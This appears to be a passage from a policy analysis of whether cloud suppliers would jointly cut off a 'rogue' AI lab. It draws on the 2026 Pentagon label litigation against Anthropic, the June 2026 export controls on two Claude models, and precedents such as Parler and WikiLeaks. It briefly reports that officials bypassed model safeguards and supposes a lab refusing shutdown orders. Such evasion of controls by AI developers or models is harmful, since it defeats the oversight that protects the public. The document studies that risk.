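Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the first label on 26 March, 27 days after the order and the ban were announced. In her final judgment on 27 August, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to impose what she called a "secondary boycott" on contractors.

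The government described in Lin's order was hardly keeping to the boycott itself. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision to label Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April, according to news reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency and NASA began to use Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model. This gave partners who noticed it another reason not to hurry to withdraw.

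The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the label, saying Anthropic faced only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (quoted in Clearinghouse). On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

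Both rulings were still in force in November. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it could not bar contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the court will probably do so, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

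CCIA, one of the trade associations that supported Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) why the September ruling worries other suppliers. Under the majority's reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motive, and declining to allow a system's use can count as "denying" it.

This could matter to a cloud provider that wanted to leave a rogue lab. Suppose the lab's models ran in military systems and the defence secretary was on the lab's side. If Amazon cut the lab off under its own terms of service, the secretary might argue that Amazon was denying the military a system it needed, and label Amazon instead. Amazon could sue, and Anthropic's experience suggests it might get some relief within a month, though the lab might not need longer than that.

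### The export controls of June 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It took both models offline that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company said the order did not specify the national security concern and called the matter a misunderstanding.

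*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to such concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

The US order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*), probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

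Customers using Fable 5 all lost it at the same time, whatever they thought of the order, so no partner had to decide anything. No other company could sell it to them, but they could still use Anthropic's older models or go to a rival. Anthropic earned at least about as much from July to September as in the whole first half of the year, so if many customers left, they either came back or others replaced them.

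The order was far more effective than Hegseth's, partly because it was clearer and went to the lab itself. Anthropic disagreed with it but obeyed within hours. A rogue lab might refuse, particularly if its leaders had nothing more to lose. The government would then have to order Amazon, Google and the other suppliers to turn off the machines, and it would need to find a law that allowed it to.

### Which conditions went with joint withdrawal

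Suppliers might withdraw together if they all see the same shock, if a legal order binds them, or if one supplier is so hard to replace that its decision determines the outcome.

| Case | Shock that everyone saw | Legal order | Hard-to-replace supplier | What suppliers or users did | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Yes | No | Card networks | Most left within ten days | Hours for the site, far longer for donations |
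| Parler, 2021 | Yes | No | Amazon, for a time | Left within three days | Five weeks |
| Project Maven, 2018 | No | No | No | Only Google left | None |
| Israeli unit, 2025 | Partly | No | No | Only Microsoft left, in part | Little or none |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | No | Microsoft | United behind the chief executive | None |
| Anthropic label, 2026 | Yes | Yes, but its scope was disputed | The cloud providers together | Agencies left and cloud providers stayed | None for Anthropic's service |
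| Export controls, 2026 | No | Yes | Anthropic itself | All users lost access at once | Nearly three weeks, for two models |

A clear legal order looks like the best predictor of withdrawal. Federal agencies began to drop Claude on the day they were told to, and Anthropic took down its own best models within hours. But orders reliably led to withdrawal only where they clearly applied. When the scope was unclear, Lockheed Martin read the order broadly because it depends on military contracts, while Microsoft read it narrowly because it had thousands of other customers who wanted Claude.

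A shared shock made companies act at the same time, but it did not determine whether they left or stayed. They all dropped Parler after the attack on the Capitol, but the largest partners all stood by the lab's leaders after Altman's dismissal and after Hegseth's post. The amount of money at stake probably explains much of the difference. Amazon could drop WikiLeaks and Parler without its shareholders noticing, while Microsoft had committed billions to OpenAI.

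The damage to a customer depended most on how hard the lost supplier was to replace. WikiLeaks easily survived losing Amazon but barely survived losing the card networks. There is little evidence that hard-to-replace suppliers led others to leave by going first. Google and Apple dropped Parler before Amazon did, and Microsoft did not need other suppliers' help in 2023. The theory of a single decision predicts this pattern for an indispensable supplier.

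A rogue lab's partners would be most likely to leave together if a court or the government gave all the hyperscalers the same clear order. Without one, they might leave together only after an event as public and as hard to dispute as the attack on the Capitol, and even that has so far led suppliers to drop only small customers.

### How the choice of cases limits the conclusion

Seven cases are too few to separate these conditions. They are also not a fair sample, because journalists write more about suppliers that drop a customer or fight publicly over one than about suppliers that ignore a petition. Employees of Google and Amazon have protested since 2021 against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 of its protesting employees in 2024, and both companies kept the contract. A full list would include many more cases like this one, so suppliers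 probably keep the customer more often than the famous cases suggest.

The set of cases is also biased in the other direction. A customer that changes its behaviour after a quiet warning from its cloud provider never becomes a case, so the most effective threats to withdraw may be missing.

The cases are not independent of one another. Amazon or Microsoft appears in nearly all of them, and their lawyers presumably remember the earlier disputes. The criticism over WikiLeaks and the lawsuit over Parler could have made Amazon more careful about dropping a customer in 2026, or the court's refusal to help Parler could have made it more willing to do so.

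The largest gap in these cases is that none combines a grave and believable accusation with a customer that its suppliers could hardly afford to lose, as a rogue lab would be. Suppliers left together when the customer's conduct had shocked many people but its business was worth little to the suppliers, while most partners of a customer worth billions doubted that it had done anything wrong. The closest evidence is still the Western companies in Russia, where the wrongdoing was plain and the most profitable businesses mostly stayed.
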